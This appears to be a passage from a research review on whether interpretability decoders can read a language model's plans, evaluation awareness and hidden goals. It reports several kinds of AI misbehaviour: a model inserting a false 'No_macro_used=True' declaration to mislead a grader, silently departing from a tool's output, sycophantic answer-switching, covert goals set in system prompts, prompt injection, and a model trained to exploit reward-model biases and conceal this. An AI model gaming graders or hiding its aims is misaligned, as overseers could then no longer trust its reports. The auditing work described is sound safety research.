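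How often the symbol appeared depended strongly on what the model was told about its situation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5 per cent of answers, and in 94 per cent when Donnelly and colleagues added to the system prompt that this was an evaluation. When they stated in the prompt that it was not an evaluation, the symbol appeared in less than 1 per cent of answers on every dataset they tested this way.

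Without such a statement, the model relied on obvious features of the question. The symbol appeared in nearly every answer on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in few answers to harmful requests. It tended to appear on prompts that the original model had described as test questions, and slightly less often on those where the original model had suspected someone of testing its behaviour. The label therefore mostly reflects whether the model recognises exam-like text, and much less whether it suspects a safety test, which is what worries auditors most.

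Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations before the model wrote it. They used linear probes, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles, all built on the original model so that none could have learned what the symbol meant. They asked the oracles whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. The scores below are AUCs, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen response with the symbol above a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

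| Method | Median over four datasets, best version |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.661 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 0.632 |

These figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best of ten or more versions. With the same choice of versions, a copy of the original model without the oracle's training reached 0.580, so the training added little. Performance also varied widely by dataset. The lens reached 0.821 on real user conversations but was close to chance on a set of prompts designed to trigger suspicion.

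In BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. A decoder that recovered only that word would therefore have seemed to read the model's belief almost perfectly.

The weak results don't contradict those of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who used a different target model and a different kind of decoder. Donnelly and colleagues also set a harder task by comparing prompts within a dataset, where the format varies less, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared evaluations with ordinary use. These two studies don't show how well an autoencoder would do on the harder task.

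Donnelly and colleagues' methods may have failed for reasons other than an inability to read beliefs. The model may not yet have recognised the test at the point where they read its activations. And because the model writes the symbol later, the methods had to predict an action as well as read a belief.

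## Testing whether a decoder reads what the model is about to do

A decoder has read a planned output only if it found a state that helps cause the model's answer. Without finding such a state, it can still correctly name an answer that the model has not yet written. It might have recovered the prompt and worked out what a model would probably write next, or picked up something in the activation that tends to accompany the answer but that the model doesn't use to produce it.

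Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the coming numbers from the model's activations, but the task requires no planning. They therefore define planning by what an internal representation causes the model to write. In forward planning, the representation causes the model to write a particular word or idea at least two tokens later. In backward planning, it also causes the model to write a context that leads up to that word or idea. For example, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing this representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" in between whether or not it knew the capital, so this would be forward planning without backward planning. Forward planning is enough for an output to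 count as planned, but backward planning is stronger evidence because it also affects the words in between.

Researchers were predicting later tokens from activations before most current decoders existed. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) inserted a single activation from GPT-J-6B, a small open model, into an unrelated prompt optimised for the purpose. An activation from "Madison Square Garden is located in" could lead the model to write "New York City". At some layers the method predicted later tokens with more than 48 per cent accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a guess based only on the preceding token. Accuracy rose to 95 per cent when the model assigned a very high probability to its own prediction.

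Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token, which favours predictable passages. The inserted activation also passed through GPT-J's remaining layers, which could have retrieved the city from a representation of the venue, just as they can produce "Paris" from a patched activation for "France". The result shows that later tokens can often be predicted from one activation, but not that the model had already selected them.

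### Sampling what the model would have done

A single reply is a poor check on a forecast, because models usually pick each token at random according to its probability. The experimenter can instead stop the model at the token whose activation the decoder receives and sample many rollouts from there. If the outcomes are $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the share of rollouts that end in outcome $y$ is

$$\hat p(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$$

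and it estimates how strongly the model favours $y$ at that point. Take again the two prompts that mention Maria's liking for pizza and ask for a dinner suggestion in slightly different words. The experimenter samples 100 rollouts from the end of each.

| Rollouts from | Pizza | Soup | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Prompt B | 10 | 80 | 10 |

A decoder that recovers the fact about Maria and answers "pizza" for both prompts matches 40 per cent of the rollouts. One that answers "pizza" for A and "soup" for B matches 75 per cent, the highest possible score with one guess per prompt. If the experimenter had sampled only one reply to each prompt, this second decoder would still have looked wrong a quarter of the time.

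With $N$ rollouts and a true share $p$, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For a true share of 70 per cent, that is about 10 percentage points with 20 rollouts and under 5 with 100. But more rollouts from the same prompt don't make up for having few prompts.

Sampling rollouts from later tokens also shows when the outcome becomes settled. If half the rollouts from the end of a prompt recommend pizza, but nearly all do once the model has written "Something with melted cheese", then the random choice of those words largely determined the recommendation. A decoder that predicted pizza with high confidence at the end of the prompt would be overconfident, because the model's state at that point had not yet settled the outcome.

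Rollouts don't show what causes the outcome, so the experimenter also has to steer the activation and sample again, then do the same with a random vector for comparison.

### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

Rhyming couplets suit this kind of test because the first line constrains a word that comes several tokens later. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model completes with a line ending in "rabbit". *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these features and injected one for "green", the final word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time.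 They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with their natural language autoencoder. The explanation at the line break mentioned "rabbit" many times, but it also mentioned things that were not in the prompt, such as somebody painting in a white jacket. To test whether the rabbit affected how the line ended, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. As in their experiment with the reward, they steered with the difference between the reconstructions from the edited and original explanations, this time at the line break. When the added vector was at least half as long as the model's own activation, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became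 the most common endings. One line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", and they put the success rate at roughly half.

The new word came at the end of the line, several tokens after the intervention, so the vector did more than make "mouse" likely as the next word. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it may have promoted any text containing "mouse", since the word appeared in the edited explanation. "Mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the steered model broke the rhyme instead of finding another way to complete the couplet. Steering at other tokens would have helped distinguish a changed plan from a general push towards text about mice, as it did in the experiment on Haiku.

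Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried a stricter intervention on Opus, replacing the activation at the line break with the edited reconstruction instead of adding a vector to it, but the rhyme didn't change. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5, where they used an autoencoder trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that on Opus the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstructor may reproduce it imperfectly.

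If the reconstructor caused the test to fail, the decoder's explanation may still have been right. If the plan matters at another layer, the decoder may have read a copy of it that the model hardly uses. The success rate of one half therefore doesn't measure how often the decoder reads plans correctly.

### Information that the model holds but does not use

Some models represent a coming rhyme at the line break without using that representation to produce the rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on three families of open models and found that the largest model in each encoded the rhyme at the line break. They then replaced the activation there with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 per cent of the new lines took the other poem's rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did, because these models relied on the last word of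 the first line throughout. A decoder that named the rhyme from Llama's activation at the line break would therefore predict it correctly from information that had almost no effect on the rhyme Llama produced.

The 63 per cent figure also shows why the number of prompts matters more than the number of rollouts. Ma and Rui sampled 20 lines for each of five pairs of prompts, and the rate varied from 40 to 90 per cent across pairs. Their 95 per cent interval, which accounts for this variation, is 48 to 78 per cent. Treating the 100 lines as independent would give a narrower interval of about 54 to 72 per cent.

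Jacopin found no plan at the line break in four smaller models (0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters). Injecting a word there made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. Replacing the whole activation at every layer changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin takes this as a limit on where the original finding holds, not a refutation of it.

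A model can also settle on a rhyme without wording the line to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen steered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, and the larger Qwen3 models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. This was a substantial effect, since these models normally rhyme only about 60 per cent of the time. To look for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from each steered line and had the steered model complete it again. The model produced the new rhyme about as often when it completed the original line, so the steered wording had not prepared for the rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) uses a related check, regenerating the last word without the first line to see whether the rest of the second line still leads to the planned rhyme. The same check on the lines about mice would show whether Opus had built them towards the new ending.

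Qwen3 does adapt its wording over shorter distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it can write "accountant". When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the planned word, the model became less likely to write "an". A decoder that returned "accountant" at this point could therefore pass a test that avoids the trouble with "mouse", because the experimenter would measure a different word from the one the decoder names.

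### Why wrong answers make the best test

Decoders can often predict a correct answer by solving the problem themselves. One competition problem asks for the largest of three distinct two-digit primes that add up to 53, two of them ending in 3 and the other in 7. The answer is 23, which a decoder that recovers the problem can also work out. But Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered 43. A decoder would not get 43 by solving the problem, so one that returned it would probably have read it from Gemma's state. The decoder's explanation listed 23, 19, 17 and several other numbers, but not 43.

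An evaluation published in July 2026 tested whether open autoencoders could reveal a model's reasoning when it can't write anything down. The researchers gave three open models about 900 school competition problems and had them answer immediately, so any reasoning had to happen in a single forward pass (one run through the layers). They decoded the activation at the last token before the answer. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each resulting explanation, and the researchers used the median grade.

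The autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B did much worse than the other two. For Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers concentrated on the 123 easiest problems. Each of these two models got 45 of them right and 78 wrong.

| What the explanation contained | Gemma, right | Gemma, wrong | Llama, right | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, among other numbers or alone | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
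| The model's answer, clearly singled out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of reasoning that could lead to the answer | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The second row is the most useful, because an explanation may mention the right answer by luck. Explanations often list several candidate numbers, and many answers are small whole numbers. An answer counted as singled out only if a reader could tell with reasonable confidence which number the model would give. Gemma's explanations met this standard for 42 per cent of its correct answers and none of its 78 wrong ones.

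A decoder that recovered the problem and solved it would produce this pattern. But the model may also settle on an answer earlier and more firmly when it knows the answer than when it is guessing, which would make correct answers easier to read. The researchers warn that the model may not have decided on its answer by the layer they decoded, about two thirds of the way through. They trained probes to predict the first token of Gemma's answer. At the last layer, the probes were right about 80 per cent of the time. At the autoencoder's layer, the probes did no better than always guessing "1", which was right 35 per cent of the time.

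The researchers had little data for these probes and call the results tentative. If the results are right, even a perfect decoder would have found few of the wrong answers in the activations, which makes it harder to attribute the decoder's correct forecasts to reading the activations. But the probes may have been too weak to detect wrong answers that a decoder could have found.

Testing whether a decoder can predict a model's wrong answer requires separate evidence that the model has already settled on that answer. The wrong answer also needs to be hard to guess. A decoder that began as a copy of the target model may make the same common mistakes when it tries to solve the problem itself, so matching on one of them is weak evidence that it read the answer from the activations.

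### Descriptions that needed no activation

The researchers also tested whether the autoencoders were precise enough to capture an answer. They compared how close each autoencoder's reconstruction and the average activation over all the problems were to the true activation. For Qwen2.5, the average was closer. They then varied one number in a single problem, the price of a can of soup, and repeated the comparison using the average over those variants. The average was closer for all three models. An autoencoder can explain most of the variance in ordinary text and still blur the difference between two versions of a problem, and so between their answers. Gemma's reconstructions did reflect some of the change in price, so the explanations contained some information about it.

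For a second baseline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received each problem and some sample explanations, but no activations, and invented explanations in the same style. A single invented explanation usually gave a worse reconstruction than the real one, but the best of ten gave one that was as good. The researchers conclude that they cannot rule out that the autoencoder infers the reasoning it hints at from its best guess at the problem and the answer.

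Such a description can be convincing. In one example, Gemma had to find the smallest positive integer $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. The explanation mentioned Carmichael numbers, a class of composite numbers whose smallest member is 561, so it seemed to reveal the mistake. When the researchers removed this mention from the explanation and steered with the difference, Gemma answered 6.

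But Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake without the explanation. When Gemma had to invent explanations from only the problem and the answer, it mentioned Carmichael numbers in three of ten attempts. Steering with vectors made from a problem's own explanation corrected 11 answers across 65 problems, and steering with vectors from another problem chosen at random corrected 10. Disturbing the activation in almost any way was sometimes enough to produce the right answer. A better test would steer the model towards a particular wrong answer, which a random disturbance is unlikely to produce.

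The researchers also tried an activation oracle on Qwen3 8B. Given activations from the text of the problem, the oracle wrote convincing solutions that led to the right answer, and it did so just as often when the model itself got the problem badly wrong.

### Forecasting answers with activation oracles

Jakkli and colleagues had found similar weaknesses in the oracle for Qwen3-32B. They gave the model arithmetic problems to answer without written reasoning and asked the oracle what the model's answer would be. The oracle's responses included 10 and 12 for every problem, whether the correct answer was 138 or −8,369. In one version of the test, the oracle received activations from the whole prompt, so it could have recovered the problem and tried to solve it, but it failed at this too. Jakkli and colleagues note that the oracle may have a fixed bias towards these numbers and may rank the correct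 answer somewhere below them.

Jakkli and colleagues also collected questions on which Qwen switches from answer A to answer B when the user hints at a preference, then justifies B in its written reasoning without mentioning the hint. They asked the oracle whether the user had influenced the answer, using ten prompts with a hint and ten without. Given the activations of the whole reply, the oracle reached an AUC of 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. It reached 0.55 when it had to predict whether Qwen would choose A or B from only the tokens just before the reply.

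A probe reached 0.77 on the sycophancy test, but Jakkli and colleagues scored it on its own training examples, which inflates the figure. The test was also small. If each of the 20 prompts contributed one score, a decoder that guessed at random would reach 0.60 about one time in five. The results give no good evidence that the oracle could predict these answers, but they don't rule out a modest ability to do so.

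The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why the model was about to change course in its reasoning, and about 5 per cent of these cases passed the text-only filter. A language model that saw only the probed words, often just a full stop and "Wait", explained none of 181 cases, but it explained 51 when it also saw the user's prompt. The problem evidently contains a good deal of information about where a model will change course.

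Rollouts would help to interpret the remaining 5 per cent. If the model was restarted many times after "Wait" and nearly always returned to the same mistake, the oracle could have read a reason already settled. If it raised a different doubt each time, a match with the original continuation would be partly luck.

### Naming the pressure, the answer and the link between them

In the sycophancy test, the auditor wants to know whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. A decoder can report both the hint and the upcoming answer without showing whether the hint changed the answer. Sood's *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome* directly tested the link between the hint and the answer on two open autoencoders, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model.

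Sood ran each question with and without some pressure, such as a statement that most people choose option C. If the answer moved to the option that the pressure favoured, Sood counted the model as swayed. This comparison supplies the ground truth that one reply cannot. With random sampling, the equivalent would be the difference between two sets of rollouts:

$$\hat p(C \mid \text{pressure}) - \hat p(C \mid \text{no pressure})$$

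The autoencoders decoded the last token of the prompt that contained the pressure, and Sood trained a simple classifier on the words in the resulting explanations. The scores below are AUCs for survey questions about opinions.

| What the classifier had to recover | AUC |
|---|---|
| The answer the model was about to give | 0.980 or higher |
| The option the pressure favoured | 0.814 and 0.922, where measurable |
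| Whether the pressure had changed the answer | 0.577 to 0.601 |

The forecast in the first row is far better than any in the maths evaluation. The model was about to answer with just a letter, so its choice may have been largely settled. Opinion questions have no correct answer for the decoder to work out, but a decoder that shares the target's tendencies could still have recovered the question and predicted the usual reply.

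The explanations contained little about whether the pressure had worked. Linear probes on the same activations did better, so the activations held information that the explanations left out. In one case, a probe using a single dimension scored 0.765, compared with 0.577 for the explanations. Sood also added a sentence to the explanations stating that the user's opinion had influenced the model. This helped the reconstructor no more than a sentence stating the opposite, which suggests that the autoencoder's training did not reward reporting this influence.

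On a second dataset, in which users state their opinions, the explanations scored between 0.829 and 0.920 at predicting whether the model would be swayed. But that dataset has only 32 distinct claims and many near-identical prompts, so the classifier may have learned which topics tend to sway the model.

### Whether an intention appears before the act

The point at which an intention appears in a decoder's output can rule out that intention as a cause of the model's action. When Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own answer of 491 instead of the rigged tool's 492 without saying so, the explanations from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoder mentioned deception. An auditor could take these mentions as evidence that the model had planned to mislead the user.

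But they appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. A model chooses each token from the activations at earlier positions and computes the new token's activation afterwards, so whatever the autoencoder found at the answer could not have caused the model to write it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model was registering the discrepancy, not carrying out a plan to deceive. Their attribution graph supports this.

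The lack of earlier references is weaker evidence than the graph. The autoencoder missed even openly stated suspicions in the blackmail test, so it could have missed an earlier intention here. The system prompt may also have contributed to the references, because it included a statement that users could not see the tool's output. A decoder that recovered this statement and the wrong number might describe the result as deception even if the model did not intend to deceive.

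Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a more troubling case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. The model was asked to write a script without macros, but it used one anyway and put the variable "No_macro_used=True" near the top. According to the explanations, the model was thinking about how a grader would judge the script and meant the variable to mislead the grader. The model's written output did not mention a grader.

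Anyone who reads a script that uses a macro but has a variable declaring that it doesn't might suspect a trick, and so might a decoder that recovers the script from the model's activations. An explanation decoded from a token after the variable is therefore weak evidence that the decoder reads what the model is about to do. An explanation from before the model had written the variable's name would be stronger evidence, particularly if a text-only model given the script up to that point did not predict the false claim.

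Rollouts from that earlier point would show how often the model goes on to add the variable. The experimenter could then remove the claim about the grader from the explanation, steer with the difference and sample again. If the model then made the false declaration less often but still used macros, and steering with random vectors had no such effect, this would be good evidence that the decoded intention helped to produce the declaration. The experimenter should also check whether the model adds the same variable to scripts without macros, where the declaration would be true and might only be a labelling habit.

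The reward experiment on Opus 4.6 used a similar intervention, but on a different model and a toy task, so it doesn't confirm what Mythos Preview intended. Even if the same method confirmed that intention, the finding would apply to only one script. Showing that the model has a lasting goal of misleading graders would take evidence from many different tasks.

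## Testing whether a decoder reads a lasting goal

Suppose a user asks a model about back pain, and a decoder returns "the assistant wants to steer the user towards pizza". A lasting goal is a tendency across many prompts, and this activation comes from only one. The decoder could also return this statement when the model has no such goal. The system prompt may contain an instruction to promote pizza. The model may have learned from documents that assistants like it promote pizza, whether or not it does so itself. Or its latest training may have consisted of texts about pizza, which left traces of the subject in all its activations.

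An auditor can test for each of these. She can delete the instruction and check whether the decoder still makes the same statement and the model still behaves the same way. She can train a second copy of the model on the documents that describe the behaviour, but not on the behaviour itself. She can train a third copy on texts about pizza that don't promote it, such as histories of the pizza oven. If the decoder makes the same statement about a copy that never steers anyone towards pizza, the statement is not evidence of a goal.

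### Instructions in the prompt

A model often works under several instructions at once, and outsiders can add more through prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a web page or email that the model reads. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to list all of these instructions. It receives activations from layer 16 of Qwen3.5-9B at the last 128 tokens of the model's reply, with no accompanying question. The decoder is the same model with a small set of added weights.

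For training, they had Qwen3.5-9B extract the instructions from about 280,000 prompts, and taught the decoder to reproduce each list from the activations. They then used reinforcement learning, with another language model as the judge and this reward:

$$r = C - 0.4H - P$$

Here $C$ is coverage, the share of the prompt's instructions that the decoder recovers. $H$ is the share of the decoder's listed items that have no support, and $P$ is a penalty for lists that are much too long or too short.

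On 1,000 test prompts from sources outside the training data, PRISM recovered 77 per cent of the instructions on average, and 2 per cent of the items it listed were unsupported. An activation oracle trained for the same target recovered 54 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, given only the text of the reply, recovered 59 per cent.

Half of the test prompts contained a covert goal or an injected command. In one, the system prompt told the assistant to push a particular academic programme by presenting every alternative as failure. PRISM recovered 84 per cent of the instructions that set covert goals and 68 per cent of the injected ones, compared with 56 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.5. PRISM therefore recovered more about the prompt from the activations than GPT-5.5 could infer from the reply. A text-only model that could read the prompt would have had a much easier task, since Qwen3.5-9B had produced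 the correct answers by reading it.

The June 2026 abstract of *PRISM* described the output as a list of "active instructions", which suggests instructions that the model is carrying out. A later version drops "active" and acknowledges that the labels don't identify which instructions the model followed or which ones shaped its reply. Gressel and colleagues made the labels before the target model replied, so the labels couldn't include this information.

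Their results on refused requests help show which kind of instruction the decoder reads. For the main tests, they kept only prompts whose covert goals or injected commands the target followed. They also tried two public benchmarks on which the target almost always refused.

| Prompts | Did the target comply? | Recovered by PRISM | Recovered by the activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert goals, main test | Yes, by selection | 84% | 44% |
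| DeceptionBench | In 9 of 300 cases | 87% | 45% |
| Injected commands, main test | Yes, by selection | 68% | 46% |
| WildJailbreak | In none of 1,500 cases | 62% | 45% |

Both decoders recovered about as many instructions when the target refused as when it complied. This comparison is rough because the prompts differ between the benchmarks and the target may name a request when refusing it. Still, an auditor who finds a covert goal on PRISM's list can't tell from the list whether the model is pursuing the goal or has rejected it.

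Much of the list seems to depend on the reply's tokens attending to the prompt. Gressel and colleagues gave the target model its original reply again but blocked that attention. Coverage fell from 77 to 54 per cent overall, and from 65 to 33 per cent on prompts with covert goals. They caution that the decoder had not been trained on activations of this kind, which may explain part of the fall. The remaining coverage must have come from the reply itself, which the model had written under the prompt's influence.

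The scoring is also lenient towards inferred motives. The judge counts an item as supported if either the prompt or the reply supports it, so a decoder that guesses a plausible purpose from the reply may not be penalized.

An experimenter could test whether a decoder reads the instructions that a model follows by adapting the paired prompts used for planned outputs. Both prompts would contain the same instruction, but the model would follow it in only one, and the decoder should list the instruction only for that prompt. Gressel and colleagues propose something similar for training, using labels that mark which instructions the model followed, refused or ignored. Passing this test would show only that the decoder can identify an instruction the model follows on one occasion. If the behaviour stops when the experimenter deletes the instruction, the model had no lasting goal of its own.

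### Facts about the model's training

Marks and colleagues (2025) built a model whose hidden goal doesn't depend on an instruction. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores replies in place of human raters. The hidden goal is to do whatever reward models score highly, even when those scores are mistaken. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoder to audit a version of Marks and colleagues' model based on Claude Haiku 3.5.

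This version of the model first trained on text that included synthetic documents about a fictional research paper from the University of Oxford. The paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

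The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and form and test hypotheses. In different runs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also let it use the autoencoder, search the training data or use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into features from a large learned list. They trained both autoencoders at a layer just before the model's midpoint, on generic text that didn't include the Oxford documents.

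Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the natural language autoencoder but no training data found the root cause in 12 to 15 per cent of runs. Without the autoencoder, they succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the reply, and decoded that reply. The explanations described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases, most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

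The natural language autoencoder still raised the agents' success rate when they could search all of the training data. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training did well without it, because a search for "reward model" found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents with all the data did worse than those limited to the first stage, apparently because they expected the problem to lie in the later training and mostly searched there.

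#### What a winning report establishes

An agent's report counted as a win if it established that the target had learned about its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. The agent could show this by naming the Oxford study, finding training data that described the biases, or decoding a statement that labelled the target's own behaviour as an example of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adapted this rubric from an earlier audit and added credit for decoded statements. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand to calibrate the grader.

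This criterion tests for stored knowledge. The model gained that knowledge in the first stage of training, before it was trained to act on the biases, so a copy trained only on the documents might satisfy much of the rubric. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. In that replication, Llama 3.3 70B was trained on the same documents, and automated questioning could get it to talk about reward-model biases after that stage alone.

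The decoded statements about the recipe are better evidence than a mention of the Oxford study, because they link the knowledge to something the model was doing. But a model can recognise a documented bias without pursuing it. The natural control is to give the same conversation, with the chocolate already in the recipe, to the copy that learned only the documents. If the explanations decoded from that copy's activations also mention reward-model biases, they reflect recognition of a documented bias.

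Fraser-Taliente and colleagues initialised the autoencoder from the audited model, so the verbalizer's weights also contained what that model had learned about the Oxford study. The verbalizer could have recovered "chocolate in a recipe" from the activation and supplied the rest from its own weights, much as Li and colleagues' decoder named favourite foods that the target had never learned. Applying the same verbalizer to the original Haiku 3.5's activations on the same text would show how often this happens.

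Fraser-Taliente and colleagues disclose the initialisation and give reasons for counting the result as a success. An auditor of a real model would also start from that model. The autoencoder's training text contained none of the synthetic documents, so they interpret its training as eliciting knowledge the model already had. Earlier agents had succeeded only with access to the model's training data, either directly or through a sparse autoencoder trained on it. Anthropic points out that in a real case, the data responsible might be very rare, or no particular data might be responsible.

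These are good reasons if the auditor wants to find out what a model has learned. The target and its copy got the information from the same training, so it matters little which of them supplied it. But the source matters a great deal if she wants to know whether the target was using that information when it added the chocolate.

The difference between layers is some evidence that the activations contributed. Autoencoders trained two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases but never the reward model behind them. If these autoencoders also started from the audited model, they had the same knowledge in their weights, and a verbalizer that only looked up each bias in its weights should have mentioned reward models at either layer. However, the autoencoders for the two layers were trained separately and may have learned to describe things differently. The result also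 means that an auditor using a decoder at the wrong layer could find many of the biases but miss their common cause.

The synthetic documents may also have made the audit easier. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and found that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations of the behaviour. A document can state a motive in words that a decoder may later repeat, whereas a demonstration shows only what the model should do.

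### The topic of the fine-tuning data

If an auditor has both the original model and the fine-tuned one, she can remove much of the prompt's influence by subtraction. She runs the same text $x$ through both models and takes the difference between their activations:

$$\delta(x) = F(x;\ \theta_{\text{ft}}) - F(x;\ \theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ for the fine-tuned ones. Both models received the same text, so anything they encode in the same way cancels out. Imagine that one number in the activation tracks whether the text is a joke and another tracks food. If the original model computes (8, 1) and the fine-tuned model (8, 4), the difference is (0, 3), which keeps the change relating to food and drops the joke. Some prompt content can survive if fine-tuning has changed how strongly the model reacts to it.

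Karvonen and colleagues gave such differences to their activation oracles in an audit of six misaligned models. They had made these models by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT on risky financial advice, reckless advice about extreme sports or bad medical advice. They always asked the oracle to describe what was happening in the text. An auditing agent then used the oracle's answer to form a hypothesis about the fine-tuned model, and a grader scored the hypothesis from 1 to 5.

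The average score was 2, about the same as an earlier method that requires tuning for each model, and slightly better than agents without access to activations. A score of 2 means the agent identified the domain of the fine-tuning, such as risky finance. To score higher, the agent had to recognise that the model was misaligned, or at least that something was wrong with it.

The models may have limited the score. Half of their fine-tuning data was ordinary chat, and only the Qwen model trained on financial advice showed misalignment outside its own subject, so Karvonen and colleagues doubt that scores above 2 were attainable for most of the models. Because most of these models had no broad goal, the low score doesn't show that the oracle would miss one. But a decoder that detects only the subject of the training data could also reach a score of 2. To rule this out, the experiment would have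 needed copies of the models fine-tuned on sound advice about the same subjects.

#### Why narrow training leaves a trace

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, most fine-tuned on false facts and the rest on harmful advice, number sequences or the Taboo game. They averaged the activation differences between the original and fine-tuned models at each of the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. They then translated these averages into words with a form of Patchscopes, and also used the averages to steer the fine-tuned models.

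Between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 words related to the fine-tuning, depending on the model. When the model trained on risky investments was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling the risk and high-growth stocks. An agent that received these results and could query the models five times identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of them. An agent without the results did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 queries.

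The web texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so the subject can't have come from the prompt. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict all of them a little better by always representing baking. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along the average difference with the corresponding part of the original model's activation:

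$$\tilde h^{\text{ft}} = P h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{T}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average difference, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $P$ picks out the part of an activation in the direction of $\bar\delta$. The replacement made all three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the trace is overfitting. The result for the third was unclear because replacing almost any part of its activations did some damage.

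Mixing 4,000 unrelated documents into 40,000 about a false fact substantially weakened the trace. When the two kinds were mixed in equal amounts, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. The extra text also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially one small Llama model. These methods found little or no trace of the kind of broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. A decoder's success on a narrowly trained model may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would read a goal acquired through ordinary training.

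The result for one of the 33 models is harder to explain by the topic of its training data. This model had learned a preference for cats from number sequences generated by another model with that preference, and none of its training data mentioned cats. The differences still yielded words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent identified the preference without querying the model. The trace here seems closer to a disposition than to the subject of a dataset. But this is a single model, and the words would look the same whether it favoured cats or was only more likely to mention them.

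### Predicting and changing behaviour across situations

A decoded goal should let an auditor predict behaviour she has not yet seen. In the open replication of the reward-model audit, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model to exploit 46 biases and left out five others described in its training documents. They then wrote 100 prompts for each of the five left out and for each of five trained biases. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one reply over another, made the model exploit both groups more often. Fine-tuning on high-scoring replies alone generalised much less well to the five biases left out.

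A model that had learned 46 unrelated habits would have no particular reason to acquire five more, so the five extra habits are evidence of something like a goal. But the documents might have taught the model that assistants behave in these ways, and the later training might have made it imitate that behaviour more. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by telling the model that a corrected reward model now penalises chocolate in recipes. A model that pursues high scores should leave the chocolate out, while one that imitates the documents might well keep adding it.

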